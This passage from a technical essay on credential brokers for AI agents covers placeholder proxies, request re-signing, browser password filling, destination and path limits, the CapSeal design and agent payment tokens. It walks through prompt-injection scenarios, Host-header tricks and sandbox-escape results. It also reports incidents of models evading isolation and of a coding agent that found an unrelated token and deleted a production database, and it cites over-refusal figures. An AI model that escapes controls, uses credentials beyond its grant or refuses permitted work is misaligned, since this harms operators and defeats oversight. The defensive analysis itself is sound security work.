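k2 = HMAC(k1, region)
k3 = HMAC(k2, service)
k4 = HMAC(k3, "aws4_request")

signature = HMAC(k4, summary of the request)
```

The summary contains the time and a hash that covers the method, the path, selected headers and usually the body. A client that has only a placeholder for the secret key produces a correctly formatted signature that AWS will reject. Replacing text at the network edge can't fix this, because the placeholder doesn't appear anywhere in the request. Varlock's *AWS SigV4 Plugin* gives this as the reason a credential proxy needs a separate method for AWS.

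The broker handles a signed request by signing it again. As NVIDIA's *AWS SigV4 Credential Signing* describes for OpenShell, the operator sets both AWS keys in the sandbox to the word `placeholder`, and the agent's code uses Amazon's ordinary software. The proxy intercepts each request, removes the invalid signature, computes a valid one with the real keys and forwards the request. Varlock's plugin also signs requests again, and it reads the region and service from the signature it removes. In OpenShell, the operator names the service in advance, and the proxy normally works out the region from the host name.

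The broker signs any request the policy allows, so the agent can still vary nearly everything in it. Large uploads are harder to handle because the proxy has to receive the whole body before it can sign it and forward the request. OpenShell's proxy rejects bodies over 10 MiB in this mode. It can instead sign the headers and mark the body as unsigned, which works for large files unless the service requires a signed body. Some clients split an upload into chunks and sign each one. OpenShell can't reproduce those signatures, so the operator has to use the unsigned-body mode for these clients.

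OpenShell's gateway, which stores the real credentials, can request temporary keys from AWS and replace them before they expire. The agent's code doesn't have to change when this happens, because it only ever has placeholders for the keys.

### Password filling in browsers

An agent that controls a browser reads pages as text or screenshots, and it acts by clicking and typing. Most websites expect a password in a form, so the secret has to appear, at least briefly, on the page the agent is reading.

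The password manager 1Password first addressed this problem for agents on Browserbase, a company that hosts browsers for them. Wang (2025), in *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser*, describes an encrypted channel from the user's device to a 1Password extension in the remote browser. The user approves each request, and the extension fills in the credentials. 1Password has since published a more detailed account of its integration with Claude on a user's Mac:

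1. The agent states which website it needs to sign in to, and may add a short reason.
2. The 1Password desktop app shows the request to the user, with matching logins already selected. The user can approve it, choose another login or refuse.
3. The app sends the approved login to the 1Password browser extension over an encrypted channel. The agent learns the login's title, username and saved websites.
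4. The agent stops reading the page. The extension checks that the page matches a website saved with the login, fills in the password and submits the form.
5. The extension verifies that the submission happened. If it failed, the extension clears every filled field before the agent starts reading again.

The agent chooses the website and the reason it gives, so a planted instruction could make it ask for the wrong login. 1Password treats both as unverified claims and shows them to the user as plain text. The method covers logins and one-time codes, but not the API keys that a command-line program needs. Every new session requires a person's approval, so an unattended agent will wait at the login page until someone responds. Once the form has gone through, the website and any script on the page have the password, as they would after an ordinary login.

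Google has published less about the agent in its Chrome browser. Parker (2025) writes in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that the agent asks the user to confirm before Chrome signs in through Google Password Manager, and that the model has no direct access to stored passwords. Parker does not say whether the agent stops reading the page while Chrome fills in the password. Without such a pause, a screenshot could capture the password if the website displays it unmasked.

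Browser Use, which makes a library for browser agents, takes a weaker approach. The model is given only the names of secrets and calls a function to type a secret, as in `type_secret('password')`. Earlier versions used placeholders between `<secret>` tags, but the current version raises an error if the model sends a placeholder to a page. The operator can restrict a secret to certain websites. Before typing the secret, the library checks the address of the frame that would receive the keystrokes, since a page can embed a frame from another site.

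The library also checks the text it returns to the model and replaces any copy of the secret with the secret's name. It looks for copies in base64, hexadecimal, reversed text and several other encodings. According to the documentation, however, this is not a sandbox. The model's code can read the real values because they are in the memory of the process that runs it. The code can also read a password back from a form field, and the library doesn't redact screenshots. The names therefore fail the disclosure test for sealed handles, although they make accidental leaks less likely. For logins that the operator doesn't want to type at all, Browser Use suggests starting from a browser profile that is already signed in, which resembles Anthropic's repository with its access attached.

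### Protocols, pinned certificates and existing software

The table compares the methods. The entries for tool servers depend on what each server's developer has built, because a server can use whatever protocol the service requires.

| | Substitution at the network edge | Tool server with a vault | Signing broker | Browser filling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent sees | A placeholder, or nothing | Tool descriptions and results | Dummy keys | Usernames and the web page |
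| What the agent can vary | Nearly the whole request | The tool's arguments | Nearly the whole request | The login it asks for, and its actions after sign-in |
| Secret in an HTTP header | Yes | Yes | Replaced by a signature | No |
| Secret in a request body | In some products | Yes | Replaced by a signature | Login forms only |
| Signed cloud requests | No | If the server signs them | Yes | No |
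| Databases | No | With a database tool | With a broker for that database | No |
| SSH | No | With a suitable tool | Through ssh-agent | No |
| WebSocket messages | Text only, in OpenShell | If the server supports them | Not covered | No |
| Clients with pinned certificates | Fail | Not affected | Fail if the proxy decrypts HTTPS | Not affected |
| Changes to existing software | Must trust a new certificate | Must use tool calls | Must trust a new certificate | Needs browser integration |

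Databases are difficult because most don't use HTTP. Vercel's firewall can allow connections to a Postgres database by domain name, but it ignores rules for adding credentials to them. Replacing a placeholder would also fail with Postgres's usual password login, because the client sends a proof computed from the password, not the password itself. hoop.dev sells a gateway that implements the Postgres protocol. The agent identifies itself to the gateway with a token that gives no rights in the database, and the gateway logs in with its own short-lived credential. This works with unmodified Postgres clients, but the vendor has to implement each database's protocol separately.

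SSH has no header to rewrite, and OpenShell's proxy can't inspect connections that aren't HTTP. Docker instead relies on the forwarded ssh-agent, which is available by default, though the operator still has to open the network to SSH connections. Docker's *Isolation layers* points out that any process in the sandbox can use the ssh-agent to sign, including a script that the AI agent has just downloaded.

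A WebSocket connection starts as an HTTP request and then carries messages in both directions. If the client sends its token in the opening request, ordinary header substitution is enough. Some services expect the token in a later message. OpenShell can replace the handle there if the operator turns this on, but only in text messages, not binary ones.

For ordinary web requests, certificates are the most likely to cause problems. Many programs use the operating system's list of trusted certificate authorities and work once the provider has added its own authority to it, but others bring their own list. In the forum thread *Docker MCP Toolkit inside Docker Sandbox*, a user reports that a search of Amazon's documentation failed because the software found a self-signed certificate in the chain. The sandbox's built-in web search worked, so the network was fine. Vercel sets the standard environment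 variables that point programs to the new certificate, but an application with its own list needs separate configuration.

Docker's sandboxes can fail in a way that is harder to diagnose. They use one proxy for programs that follow the system's proxy settings and another to catch traffic from programs that ignore them. Both enforce the network policy, but only the first adds credentials. A program that ignores the settings will reach the service and receive an authentication error, even if the operator has stored the key correctly.

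Certificate pinning is the one problem that configuration can't solve. A pinned client accepts only a particular certificate or public key for its service, regardless of which certificate authorities the machine trusts. Automatic updaters often pin certificates, as do some service providers' software libraries. If the operator exempts the service's domain from decryption, the connection will succeed, but the proxy can no longer find the placeholder in it. To use that client, the operator has to either put the real secret in the sandbox or run the client outside the sandbox, behind a tool server.

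## Limiting what a handle can be used for

A planted issue can still make the support agent use a token that the agent can't read or reveal. The agent's code writes nearly the whole request, and GitHub will do anything the token permits. The operator can ask for a narrower token, but only in the ways GitHub offers. GitHub's permission to write to issues, for example, covers closing and editing them as well as adding labels. A broker handles every request that carries the secret, so it can enforce finer rules than the service offers.

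### Destination

Destination binding means that the broker redeems a handle only for named hosts, as with the list of allowed hosts in a Tokenizer box. Comparing host names as strings is not enough, because an HTTPS client gives its destination's name up to three times. It first looks up the name in DNS to get a numeric address. It then connects to that address and sends the name unencrypted in the TLS handshake, which sets up the encryption. Finally, it repeats the name in the Host header of the encrypted request. Ordinary programs use the same name each time, but a hijacked agent can write code that uses different names.

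For example, the code could connect to the attacker's address and give `api.github.com` as the name in the handshake. A proxy that checked only this name would add the token and deliver it to the attacker. The code could also connect to an allowed server and put a different name in the Host header, a technique called domain fronting. Some large hosting networks serve many customers' websites from the same machines and use the Host header to choose between them. The token could then reach a site that the attacker rents on the same network.

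Vercel warns that its firewall doesn't prevent such a mismatch by default. The firewall doesn't decrypt requests to domains without special rules, so it can't read their Host headers. When it decrypts a request to add a credential, the operator can also have it overwrite the Host header with the allowed name. For other domains, Vercel recommends allowing only narrow, single-purpose host names.

A stricter check comes from microsandbox, a sandbox that runs an agent's code in a virtual machine. According to microsandbox's *Secrets*, the proxy compares a secret's allowed hosts with the DNS answers and TLS identity it has observed. By default, the process works like this:

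1. The proxy handles the sandbox's DNS lookups and records which addresses came back for each name.
2. When the agent's code opens an encrypted connection, the proxy reads the server name from the handshake. The name must be on the secret's list, and a lookup of that name from the same sandbox must have returned the address the code is connecting to.
3. The proxy opens its own encrypted connection to the server under the same name. A server without a valid certificate for the name fails at this point.
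4. The proxy decrypts the agent's request and refuses it if the Host header gives a different name.
5. If everything agrees, the proxy replaces the placeholder and forwards the request.

microsandbox's own tests include both tricks. In one, the client connects to a test server under an allowed name that the sandbox has never looked up. The request fails even though the test turns off certificate checking, so the DNS record is enough to stop it. In another, a request with a mismatched Host header never reaches the server. A test of the microsandbox network code covers shared addresses. The sandbox has looked up `pypi.org`, which the policy allows, and the code then connects to the same address as `evil.com`. The proxy refuses, whereas a rule based on the address alone would have let it through.

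The DNS record also has a weakness. Microsandbox's *DNS* explains that code in the sandbox can send lookups to any DNS server the network policy allows it to reach. An attacker's DNS server could presumably answer that `api.github.com` is at the attacker's address, leaving only the certificate check to protect the token. To prevent this, microsandbox advises operators to block DNS traffic to anything except its own gateway.

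According to microsandbox's *TLS interception*, the proxy doesn't inspect connections to domains that the operator has exempted from decryption, or connections that use the newer QUIC protocol. The proxy can't add a secret to traffic it can't read, so the token is safe on these connections, but the agent can send other data through them.

Some brokers forward a placeholder sent to the wrong host and others block it. microsandbox's *Sandboxes that lie about their secrets* argues that the right response depends on the case. A debugging log that contains a placeholder is harmless, so the proxy can let it through unchanged. But if an installation script tries to send out a publishing token while the sandbox is building a release, blocking the request is not enough, because nobody should trust the finished release. The operator can set microsandbox to shut down the whole sandbox in that case.

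Destination binding protects the token much better than it protects the company's data. NVIDIA warns that data could leave through any endpoint an operator allows. On GitHub, a hijacked support agent could read the private repository and paste its code into a public comment, where the attacker could read it. Destination binding would not stop this, because every request would go to `api.github.com`.

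### Method and path

An HTTP request has a method, such as GET for reading or POST for creating something, and a path that identifies what it acts on. With Vercel's firewall, the operator could let the support agent read the public repository and write only to the issue that started the run:

```
"api.github.com": [
  { match: GET,  path starts with "/repos/acme/app/"
    → add the token },
  { match: POST, path is "/repos/acme/app/issues/412/comments"
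             or "/repos/acme/app/issues/412/labels"
    → add the token },
  { everything else → respond with 403 }
]
```

The last rule is needed because, in Vercel's design, a rule's conditions decide only which requests get the credential. A request that matches no rule still goes to GitHub, but without the token. A planted instruction could supply a token for the attacker's own account, and the agent could then upload files to that account. The last rule makes the proxy refuse such requests without contacting GitHub. The firewall applies the first rule that matches, so an unconditional rule at the top would override everything below it.

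Small errors in a path can also matter. Without its final slash, the first rule would also match a private repository called `acme/app-internal`. The rules above block GitHub's code search, which has its own path and can return results from any repository the token can read. The agent can search a local copy of the public code instead.

A rule may also exist without being enforced. NVIDIA's *Security Best Practices* describes two modes for request rules in its OpenShell sandboxes. In "enforce" mode, the proxy blocks a request that matches no rule. In "audit" mode, it only records the violation, so the agent can still write or delete. NVIDIA recommends starting with "audit" to see what the agent normally does and then switching to "enforce". Until the operator switches, these rules don't block any requests.

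Restricting a handle by method and path works well for services that give every action its own address, but not all do. GitHub has a second interface, GraphQL, in which nearly every request is a POST to `/graphql` and the body determines whether it reads an issue or deletes one. An operator who allows that path therefore allows all of these actions. Blocking it breaks GitHub's own command-line program, which uses GraphQL for many commands.

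### The request body

To go further, the broker has to look inside the body. It can compare the body with a schema, a description of which fields a request may contain and what type of value each may have. For the request that adds labels, a schema in the JSON Type Definition format could look like this:

```
{ "properties": {
    "labels": { "elements": { "enum": ["bug", "duplicate", "question"] } }
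} }
```

The broker would reject any other label and any extra field. This works because the operator can list every acceptable value in advance. Comments are harder to restrict, because the schema can require a single text field called `body` and the broker can limit its length, but neither check distinguishes a helpful reply from a dangerous one. The operator could restrict the agent to a list of standard replies, but the company probably wanted a language model because standard replies weren't good enough.

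### Number of uses, lifetime and revocation

A quota limits how often the agent can redeem a handle. The support agent needs only one comment per run, and a quota of one prevents a hijacked run from flooding an issue with spam. To enforce a quota, the broker has to keep a count, which a stateless proxy like Tokenizer can't do by itself. A per-run quota still allows a hundred comments if an attacker files a hundred issues, so the company also needs an overall limit.

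A short lifetime does little against prompt injection, because a planted instruction takes effect within seconds and the next issue starts a new run with a new handle. It mainly helps afterwards, against a copied handle or a process the attacker has left running in the sandbox. The secret has its own lifetime, so a handle can expire in ten minutes while the token behind it lasts a year.

An operator can revoke access early, either as a planned step or in an emergency, but this does not undo what the agent has already done, such as posting a comment. An example in Cloudflare's *Handle outbound traffic* gives a sandbox access to a data store while a setup script runs, then removes that access before the session continues. Vercel lets the operator replace a running sandbox's network policy without restarting the sandbox. At E2B, another sandbox provider, the proxy looks up a secret's current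 value for every request, so a replacement takes effect on the next request. If the lookup fails, the proxy omits the header and the service receives the request without a credential.

The table adds these limits to the support agent one at a time and assumes that an attacker fully controls what the agent does.

| Limit added | Rule for the support agent | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
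| Destination | Only `api.github.com` | Anything the token permits, including publishing private code and changing the public repository |
| Method and path | Read the public repository; add comments and labels to issue 412 | Post any text and any labels on issue 412, as often as they like |
| Request body | Three permitted labels; comments of up to 2,000 characters | Post many short comments and choose the wrong label |
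| Number of uses | One comment and one label request per run | Post one bad comment and choose the wrong label |
| Lifetime | Ten minutes | The same, within ten minutes |
| Revocation | The handle ends with the run, or earlier if the operator intervenes | The same, until the handle ends |

Most of the improvement comes from restricting the method and path, which blocks access to the private repository. The one remaining comment still appears under the company's name, and an attacker could use it to tell users to install a malicious "fix".

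### CapSeal

Jin and colleagues published CapSeal in April 2026, and their design enforces all of these limits in a single broker. The broker runs on the same machine as the agent. The agent reaches it through MCP tools, and each request goes through six stages:

1. Registration. The agent's process opens a session with the broker. The operating system tells the broker which process is calling, so the process can't claim to be another one.
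2. Capability request. The agent states what it intends to do, which stored secret it needs, and a scope, such as one method, host and path.
3. Policy evaluation. The broker compares the request with the operator's policy, and grants it, refuses it or requires further approval. If it relies on an outside policy service that doesn't answer, it refuses.
4. Invocation. The agent presents the handle it has received, together with the content of the request.
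5. Mediated execution. The broker checks the session, the handle and the scope, adds the secret and carries out the action itself.
6. Audit export. The broker produces cryptographic evidence of what happened, from a log designed to reveal any later changes.

Revocation is a separate operation that disables a handle immediately.

In the second stage, the agent proposes its own limits. A hijacked agent can request every repository and every method, so the protection depends on the operator's policy in the third stage. If that policy approves whatever the agent requests, an attacker who controls the agent can choose the handle's scope.

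A handle works only in the session that the broker issued it for. Each invocation carries a sequence number that must increase, a random value that the broker accepts only once, and a timestamp in milliseconds. The broker proceeds only if the session is active, the handle is valid, the message is fresh and the agent has quota left. Resending a recorded message therefore fails. These checks don't stop a hijacked agent from sending a new message in its own session, because that message is valid.

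For HTTP, the broker checks the method, host and path, then the size of the body and the headers. It rejects any authorization header the agent supplies, which also prevents the agent from sending an attacker's token. It checks the body against a schema and, if they don't match, denies the request before using the credential. The paper's example allows only POST requests to one path on one host, with a body formatted as a chat request to a language model.

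Jin and colleagues decided against a general proxy because it would leave the agent too much control over routing. The agent could redirect requests, change their contents or smuggle a credential into a parameter that the proxy checks only loosely. The drawback of their choice is that existing programs can't send their own requests through CapSeal, a limitation it shares with other tool servers.

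Jin and colleagues also rejected a signing service for SSH, such as a forwarded ssh-agent. A signing service receives the data for a login but not the commands that follow, so it can't distinguish a login to read a log file from a login to erase the server's disk. They argue that its security would depend on forwarding restrictions that are hard to enforce. Instead, CapSeal's broker logs in and runs the command itself. The scope sets the remote host, the user, how the command must begin, and the maximum number of arguments and amount of output. Anyone whose scripts depend on a forwarded ssh-agent will have to rewrite them.

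The broker also compares the SSH server's host key with a pinned one, because an attacker might redirect the connection to a different machine under the same name. The paper's sample request has only `ssh-ed25519` in the pinned-key field. That is a key type, which many servers share, so a working deployment would need the key itself or its fingerprint.

### What the CapSeal tests measured

Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two baselines that gave the agent the secret directly. For each protocol, they ran a legitimate task, a prompt that tried to extract the credential, and a prompt that tried to use it on a forbidden host, path or command. The runs were scripted and used fixed prompts.

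| Result | Baseline 1 | Baseline 2 | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP key leakage | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| SSH key leakage | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Unauthorized use, HTTP | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Unauthorized use, SSH | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Legitimate tasks completed, both protocols | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In the HTTP leakage test, both baselines leaked the key in every trial and CapSeal never did, as expected when the agent doesn't have the key. But the tests don't show that CapSeal's limits prevent misuse. No unauthorized request succeeded, even against the baselines that lacked those limits, so the tests couldn't show an improvement. The reported confidence interval for unauthorized use, 0 to 3.7%, corresponds to about a hundred trials in each case. More trials of the same kind wouldn't help, because the test needs attacks that succeed against the baselines, such as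 a request that GitHub would accept but the company wouldn't want. The SSH leakage test has the same problem.

The speed measurements are more informative. In 500 trials per protocol, CapSeal added a median of 0.149 ms to an HTTP request and 0.208 ms to an SSH command. The targets were local, and the SSH figure excludes login time. The overhead would still be negligible next to a language model call, which usually takes seconds, but waiting for a person's approval, if a policy requires it, would take much longer.

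CapSeal was also faster than Jin and colleagues' own reconstructions of the enforcement steps in two other security systems for agents, CaMeL and ClawKeeper. Because they tested reconstructions, without a live model, the comparison is weak evidence of how the original systems perform.

### Payment tokens

Agents that shop on someone's behalf need to pay without exposing a card number. A purchase suits a limited handle well because it has one recipient and a known price. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes a Shared Payment Token, which Stripe offers in private preview, as a limited reference to a stored payment method. "Agent" in Stripe's description includes the shopping application around the language model. A purchase works like this:

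1. The application collects the buyer's payment details, and Stripe stores them.
2. The application asks Stripe for a token and specifies the seller, the currency, a maximum amount and an expiry time.
3. The application sends the token to the seller.
4. The seller presents the token to Stripe, which takes the payment and notifies both sides.

A Stripe shared payment token works only for the named seller, so a thief can't spend it at another shop. The seller, rather than the agent, presents this handle to Stripe, which acts as the broker. The seller can see the card's brand and last four digits, but not the full number. According to Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object*, a token stops working when payments reach its limit, it expires, the seller has resolved it or the issuer revokes it. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported in March that the payment companies Affirm and Klarna were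 using these tokens.

As with CapSeal's scopes, it matters who sets the limits. The sample request in Stripe's *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken* sets a maximum of $10, and the application authenticates the request with its secret Stripe key, an ordinary bearer credential. If the language model could make this request, an attacker could choose the seller and the amount by hiding an instruction on a product page. The limits protect the buyer only if another part of the application sets them based on what the buyer approved.

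Limiting a token to one seller, amount and expiry time doesn't control which item is bought or where it is sent. A hijacked agent could still order the wrong item from that seller or have the order delivered to the attacker's address. The application can attach a shopping cart's identifier to the token, which would help if the seller checks that the cart hasn't changed.

The card networks' tokens are less restrictive about the seller. In American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce*, a Stripe executive describes Visa and Mastercard tokens that reflect a customer's intent but work with any seller that accepts them. The agent therefore doesn't need a new token for each shop, but the other limits matter more. PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers* explains that Visa users can set spending limits, choose permitted types of merchant or require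 approval, and that these rules load directly into Visa's payment network.

Visa has the user authenticate a purchase instruction with a passkey, a login key stored on their device. The agent then gives the payment credentials to the merchant, sometimes by filling in an ordinary checkout form. The agent therefore handles credentials that a merchant can charge, and a planted instruction could make it enter them on the wrong website. The user's card number stays hidden, but whether a thief could spend the copied credentials depends on how strictly the network matches the payment to the user's instruction.

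Mastercard likewise offers "Agentic Tokens" with programmable controls on each transaction, and can send the merchant a record of the cart's contents, the spending limit and the period in which the purchase is valid. The merchant can then notice a substituted item even if its price is within the spending limit. The Paypers' *[MPE 2026] Strategic talks* reported that 99% of card issuers could support Mastercard's agent tokens, but that pilots were still running and European merchants had not yet initiated their first such payments.

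## Does keeping the secret from the agent stop its theft?

Limits on a handle reduce what a hijacked agent can do while it runs. Most operators adopt handles for a different reason, which is to stop an attacker from taking the credential away. The argument that handles achieve this has three premises:

1. An attacker who steers the agent obtains at most what the model and its sandbox can read.
2. The secret is never there.
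3. The handle, which is there, is worthless elsewhere.

Therefore the attacker cannot leave with a reusable credential.

If the support agent holds a placeholder when it reads the planted issue, it may still obey the hidden comment, but the attacker receives only a string that GitHub rejects. The main appeal of this argument is that it doesn't depend on the model resisting the injection. CapSeal's HTTP test, in which the broker stopped every leak, fits the argument well. But all three premises are about the operator's setup, and any of them can be false.

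### When the sandbox fails

An agent that breaks out of its sandbox can read whatever is on the machine outside, possibly including the broker's secrets. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this ability. The model gets a shell inside a container, a common type of sandbox, and has to reach a hidden "flag" outside it. A second sandbox with no known weaknesses surrounds the test. The ways out include configuration mistakes, excessive privileges and flaws in the operating system's kernel. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview saturated the benchmark, so the benchmark can no longer distinguish between the strongest models. Because the benchmark is built around known kinds of weakness, this result doesn't prove that a model can escape a well-maintained sandbox, but not all sandboxes are well maintained.

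Models have also bypassed isolation outside benchmarks. OpenAI reports that in July 2026 its models circumvented controls meant to keep them off the internet during internal cybersecurity evaluations, and attacked the company's internal systems. The incident also involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion that an autonomous agent system carried out from start to finish, reaching several credentials used by the company's services.

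An attacker can sometimes reach a secret outside the sandbox without escaping it. Cline, an open-source coding assistant, used an agent much like the support agent to sort new GitHub issues. The security researcher adnanthekhan explains in *Clinejection* that this agent's GitHub token had restricted permissions, and the tokens for publishing new versions of Cline were in a separate nightly job. Both jobs could use the same cache, a store of downloaded files. A planted issue title could make the agent run an attacker's code, which could leave altered files in the cache. The nightly job would then load those files and run the attacker's code alongside the publishing tokens. In tests on a copy of the repository, the model ran the planted command every time. Sealing the agent's token would not have helped, because the attacker had no use for it.

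The best reply is to draw the boundary more carefully. If a program runs files that the agent can write, the operator must assume an attacker can read everything that program can read. Cline later removed the cache from the jobs that handle publishing credentials.

The broker's location also affects how easily an attacker can reach the keys. Docker's proxy and the keychain are on the user's own machine, so code that escapes onto that machine is close to the real keys. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a service for running agents on repositories. The agent, the gateway that holds tool-server credentials and the proxy that holds the model provider's key run in separate containers on one virtual machine, so an agent that took over the virtual machine could presumably reach all three. If the broker runs on a different machine, the attacker needs a second break-in. If the operator leaves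 a readable token in an environment variable, the attacker can take it without breaking out of the agent's environment.

Keeping a secret out of the sandbox can still prevent its theft when the sandbox leaks data. Researchers at the security company BeyondTrust found that Amazon's Code Interpreter, which runs code for agents, allowed DNS queries in a mode that customers expected to be isolated from the network. Code in the sandbox could use those queries to send out data, including a placeholder for the secret, but an attacker would gain nothing from the placeholder.

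### Secrets that arrive by other routes

Sealing protects only the secrets that the operator has put behind the broker. In the course of its work, an agent comes across others.

Users supply some credentials themselves, often without noticing. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) includes 22 test tasks in which a user asks an agent to send an email, upload a file, create a document or add a row to a spreadsheet. The request is reasonable, but the material, such as a configuration file or a debugging note, contains credentials in plain text. The outside service receives them, and the local log of tool calls keeps another copy.

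Other secrets are already on the machine. The coding assistant that Udinmwen describes repeatedly read entire configuration files across ten sessions and leaked production passwords and tokens for a personnel system. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) points to another route, through skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that users install to prepare an agent for a particular task. The scripts inherit access to the machine's credential stores, so they can read passwords that the operator never meant to give the agent.

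An agent may even search for credentials it wasn't given. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. A coding agent doing a routine task in a test environment found that its credential didn't match. It searched unrelated files, found an API token with full privileges, and deleted the production database and its backups. No attacker was involved. A broker that refuses a request puts the agent in a similar situation, because its authorised route has failed and it could try any readable credential nearby instead.

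Cloud platforms can also put credentials within an agent's reach. A program on a cloud machine often gets its access keys from a metadata service, a local address that supplies temporary keys so that nobody has to store permanent ones in a file. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* warns that any code inside an agent's virtual machine can get the keys this way. Smith (2026), in *A Package Name Was All It Took*, describes a function in Amazon's software for these agents that installed Python packages by building a shell command. A BeyondTrust researcher found that a specially written package name could add another command. If the customer had given the sandbox a role, meaning a set of permissions in Amazon's cloud, the added command could fetch the role's temporary keys. Amazon's first fix was incomplete, and the researcher got around it. Smith quotes an analyst's comment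 that "the sandbox held as it is designed to do". In this case, only the first premise was true.

Once a readable secret is in the sandbox, the operator again depends on the model's judgement. *CredLeakBench* (2026) tested how agents handle credentials when they receive phishing messages. When the task explicitly asked the agent to log in, the models leaked sensitive information in 19.9% to 76.7% of cases. Without that request, every model leaked less but also refused more legitimate work. Claude Opus 4.8's leak rate fell from 31.2% to 1.8%, while the share of legitimate requests it refused rose from 6.6% to 88.3%.

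The argument applies to each secret separately, which is the best reply to these objections. It can hold for the GitHub token and fail for a database password in a forgotten file, and the operator can then remove or seal that password too. For Amazon's cloud, BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* recommends creating the Code Interpreter and the hosted browser without a role when they don't need one, which leaves no role keys to steal. AgentCore's other two environments for running agents require a role, so the operator can only narrow that role's permissions. For pasted keys, Kenney and colleagues suggest blocking anything in the chat that looks like a credential and offering the user a one-click connection instead.

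Removing every secret is difficult because coding agents need compilers, scripts and other tools from the machine they run on. GitHub considered installing these tools inside the agent's container, but this would have duplicated existing set-up work and required the firewall to allow more destinations. Instead, GitHub gives the agent a read-only view of the virtual machine's whole file system and covers selected paths with empty directories. This doesn't protect secrets in paths that nobody thought to cover.

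### Using the handle without leaving

An attacker can still use a handle from inside the sandbox, even if it doesn't work anywhere else. The planted issue could make the agent start a program in the sandbox that fetches further instructions from the attacker's server and sends requests through the broker. The broker would add the real token to each request, as it does for the agent's ordinary work.

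The argument concludes only that the attacker can't leave with a reusable credential, so this objection doesn't refute it. The attacker's access ends when the operator closes the session or revokes the handle, whereas the tokens in Anthropic's earlier design would have let a thief start new sessions.

However, the argument covers only credentials that exist before the attack, and many services will create new ones on request. On GitHub, a token with administrative rights over a repository can be used to register a deploy key, an SSH key that gives access to that repository. A hijacked agent with such a token behind its handle could register a key generated by the attacker. The attacker would then have lasting access without ever seeing the token, and revoking the handle would not remove the key.

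Destination binding alone does not close this gap, but the operator can close it by using a token without administrative rights or by having the broker block requests that create credentials. The support agent's rules already block such requests, because they let it write only comments and labels on one issue.

### The Corvic experiments

In September 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested whether a working product keeps a secret out of the agent's reach. They work at Corvic, and the product was the company's own Corvic Security Vault. They begin by dividing the way an agent loses a credential into five stages:

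1. Introduction. A user's message, a source file or a tool server's configuration contains a reusable secret.
2. Propagation. Ordinary operation copies the secret into logs, memory stores and other places.
3. Trigger. A prompt injection, a malicious tool response or a plain mistake by the model leads to disclosure or misuse.
4. Execution. The token's broad privileges allow someone to read, change, delete or publish data, or to move on to other systems.
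5. Persistence. The token keeps working outside the original agent, user and session.

Kenney and colleagues argue that a vault can eliminate introduction and propagation, since a secret that never enters the agent's environment leaves no copies there. They say a vault does not by itself address execution or persistence, because an agent without the secret can still take a destructive action that the vault permits. This reason is good for execution but less convincing for persistence, since nobody can replay a token that never left the vault.

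Corvic's vault keeps a record, called a connector, for each outside service. The connector contains the service's address, the secret and the header the secret goes in. The agent's code receives only the connector's identifier, and the vault adds the secret to requests to the connector's host.

Kenney and colleagues ran two experiments in the product's Python sandbox on 27 September 2026, each with one connector. In the first, they used FRED, the economic data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and mainly searched the sandbox for secrets. In the second, they used GitHub and tested whether the vault authenticated requests to that host and no other. They wrote down the expected result of every probe in advance.

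Kenney and colleagues' design needed a positive control, in which an authenticated request to GitHub had to succeed, and negative controls, in which requests to other hosts had to arrive without the credential. With only the negative controls, a sandbox with no network connection would have passed.

| Probe | Result |
|---|---|
| Request the authenticated user's details from GitHub | Succeeded, although the agent's code supplied no credential |
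| Send requests to services that echo what they receive | No authorization header and nothing resembling a token came back |
| Request OpenAI's list of models | Refused for lack of a key, in both experiments |
| Search the environment variables | 20 variables, none with a recognisable secret |
| Look in 12 usual places for credential files | None of the files existed |
| Inspect the GitHub request before it left the program | No authorization header |
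| Contact the Amazon and Google metadata services | No answer within six seconds |

All 16 of the probes Kenney and colleagues evaluated met expectations, but one connector didn't work. FRED rejected its request because the connector's record put the key in the Authorization header, while FRED requires it in the web address. Kenney and colleagues scored whether connectors worked separately from whether they were secure, so this failure doesn't count against the 16. The key did not leak, but an agent can't do its job with a broken connector, and the PocketOS agent began searching for another credential after a similar failure.

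The failure also weakens the FRED experiment as evidence. No authenticated request succeeded in that experiment, so its echo probes can't show whether the vault was withholding the key from other hosts or wasn't adding it to any request. The evidence that the vault was working and selective comes from the GitHub experiment, which used two echo services and one unrelated API.

The echo services weren't approved destinations either, so the probes tested destination binding and not reflection, in which an approved service returns the secret to the agent. Kenney and colleagues list other things they left out, including redirects, DNS tricks and the capture of renewed OAuth tokens. They searched for secrets by pattern, which can miss unfamiliar formats. They also ran no prompt injection against an agent, and they call this the most valuable next test. The experiments therefore support the premise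 that the secret isn't in the sandbox, but they cover only one product on one day, and the product's makers ran them.

Kenney and colleagues also used their own judgement, not measurements, to score eight threats before and after adding a vault. Each score is a likelihood from 1 to 5 multiplied by an impact from 1 to 5.

| Threat | Without a vault | With a vault |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
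| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Theft of a credential through another host | 20 | 4 |
| Discovery of a credential in the sandbox | 20 | 4 |
| Connector with too many privileges | 20 | 15 |
| Replay of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

The pattern is plausible even if the exact numbers mean little. Theft scores fall the most, while an over-privileged connector remains nearly as dangerous as before because the vault doesn't change what the token may do. Kenney and colleagues write that the scores for over-privileged connectors and indirect prompt injection change least, but by their figures the score for misconfigured connectors changes even less. The first two do have the highest remaining scores, and both concern what an agent does with its access.

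### Replay, revocation and rotation

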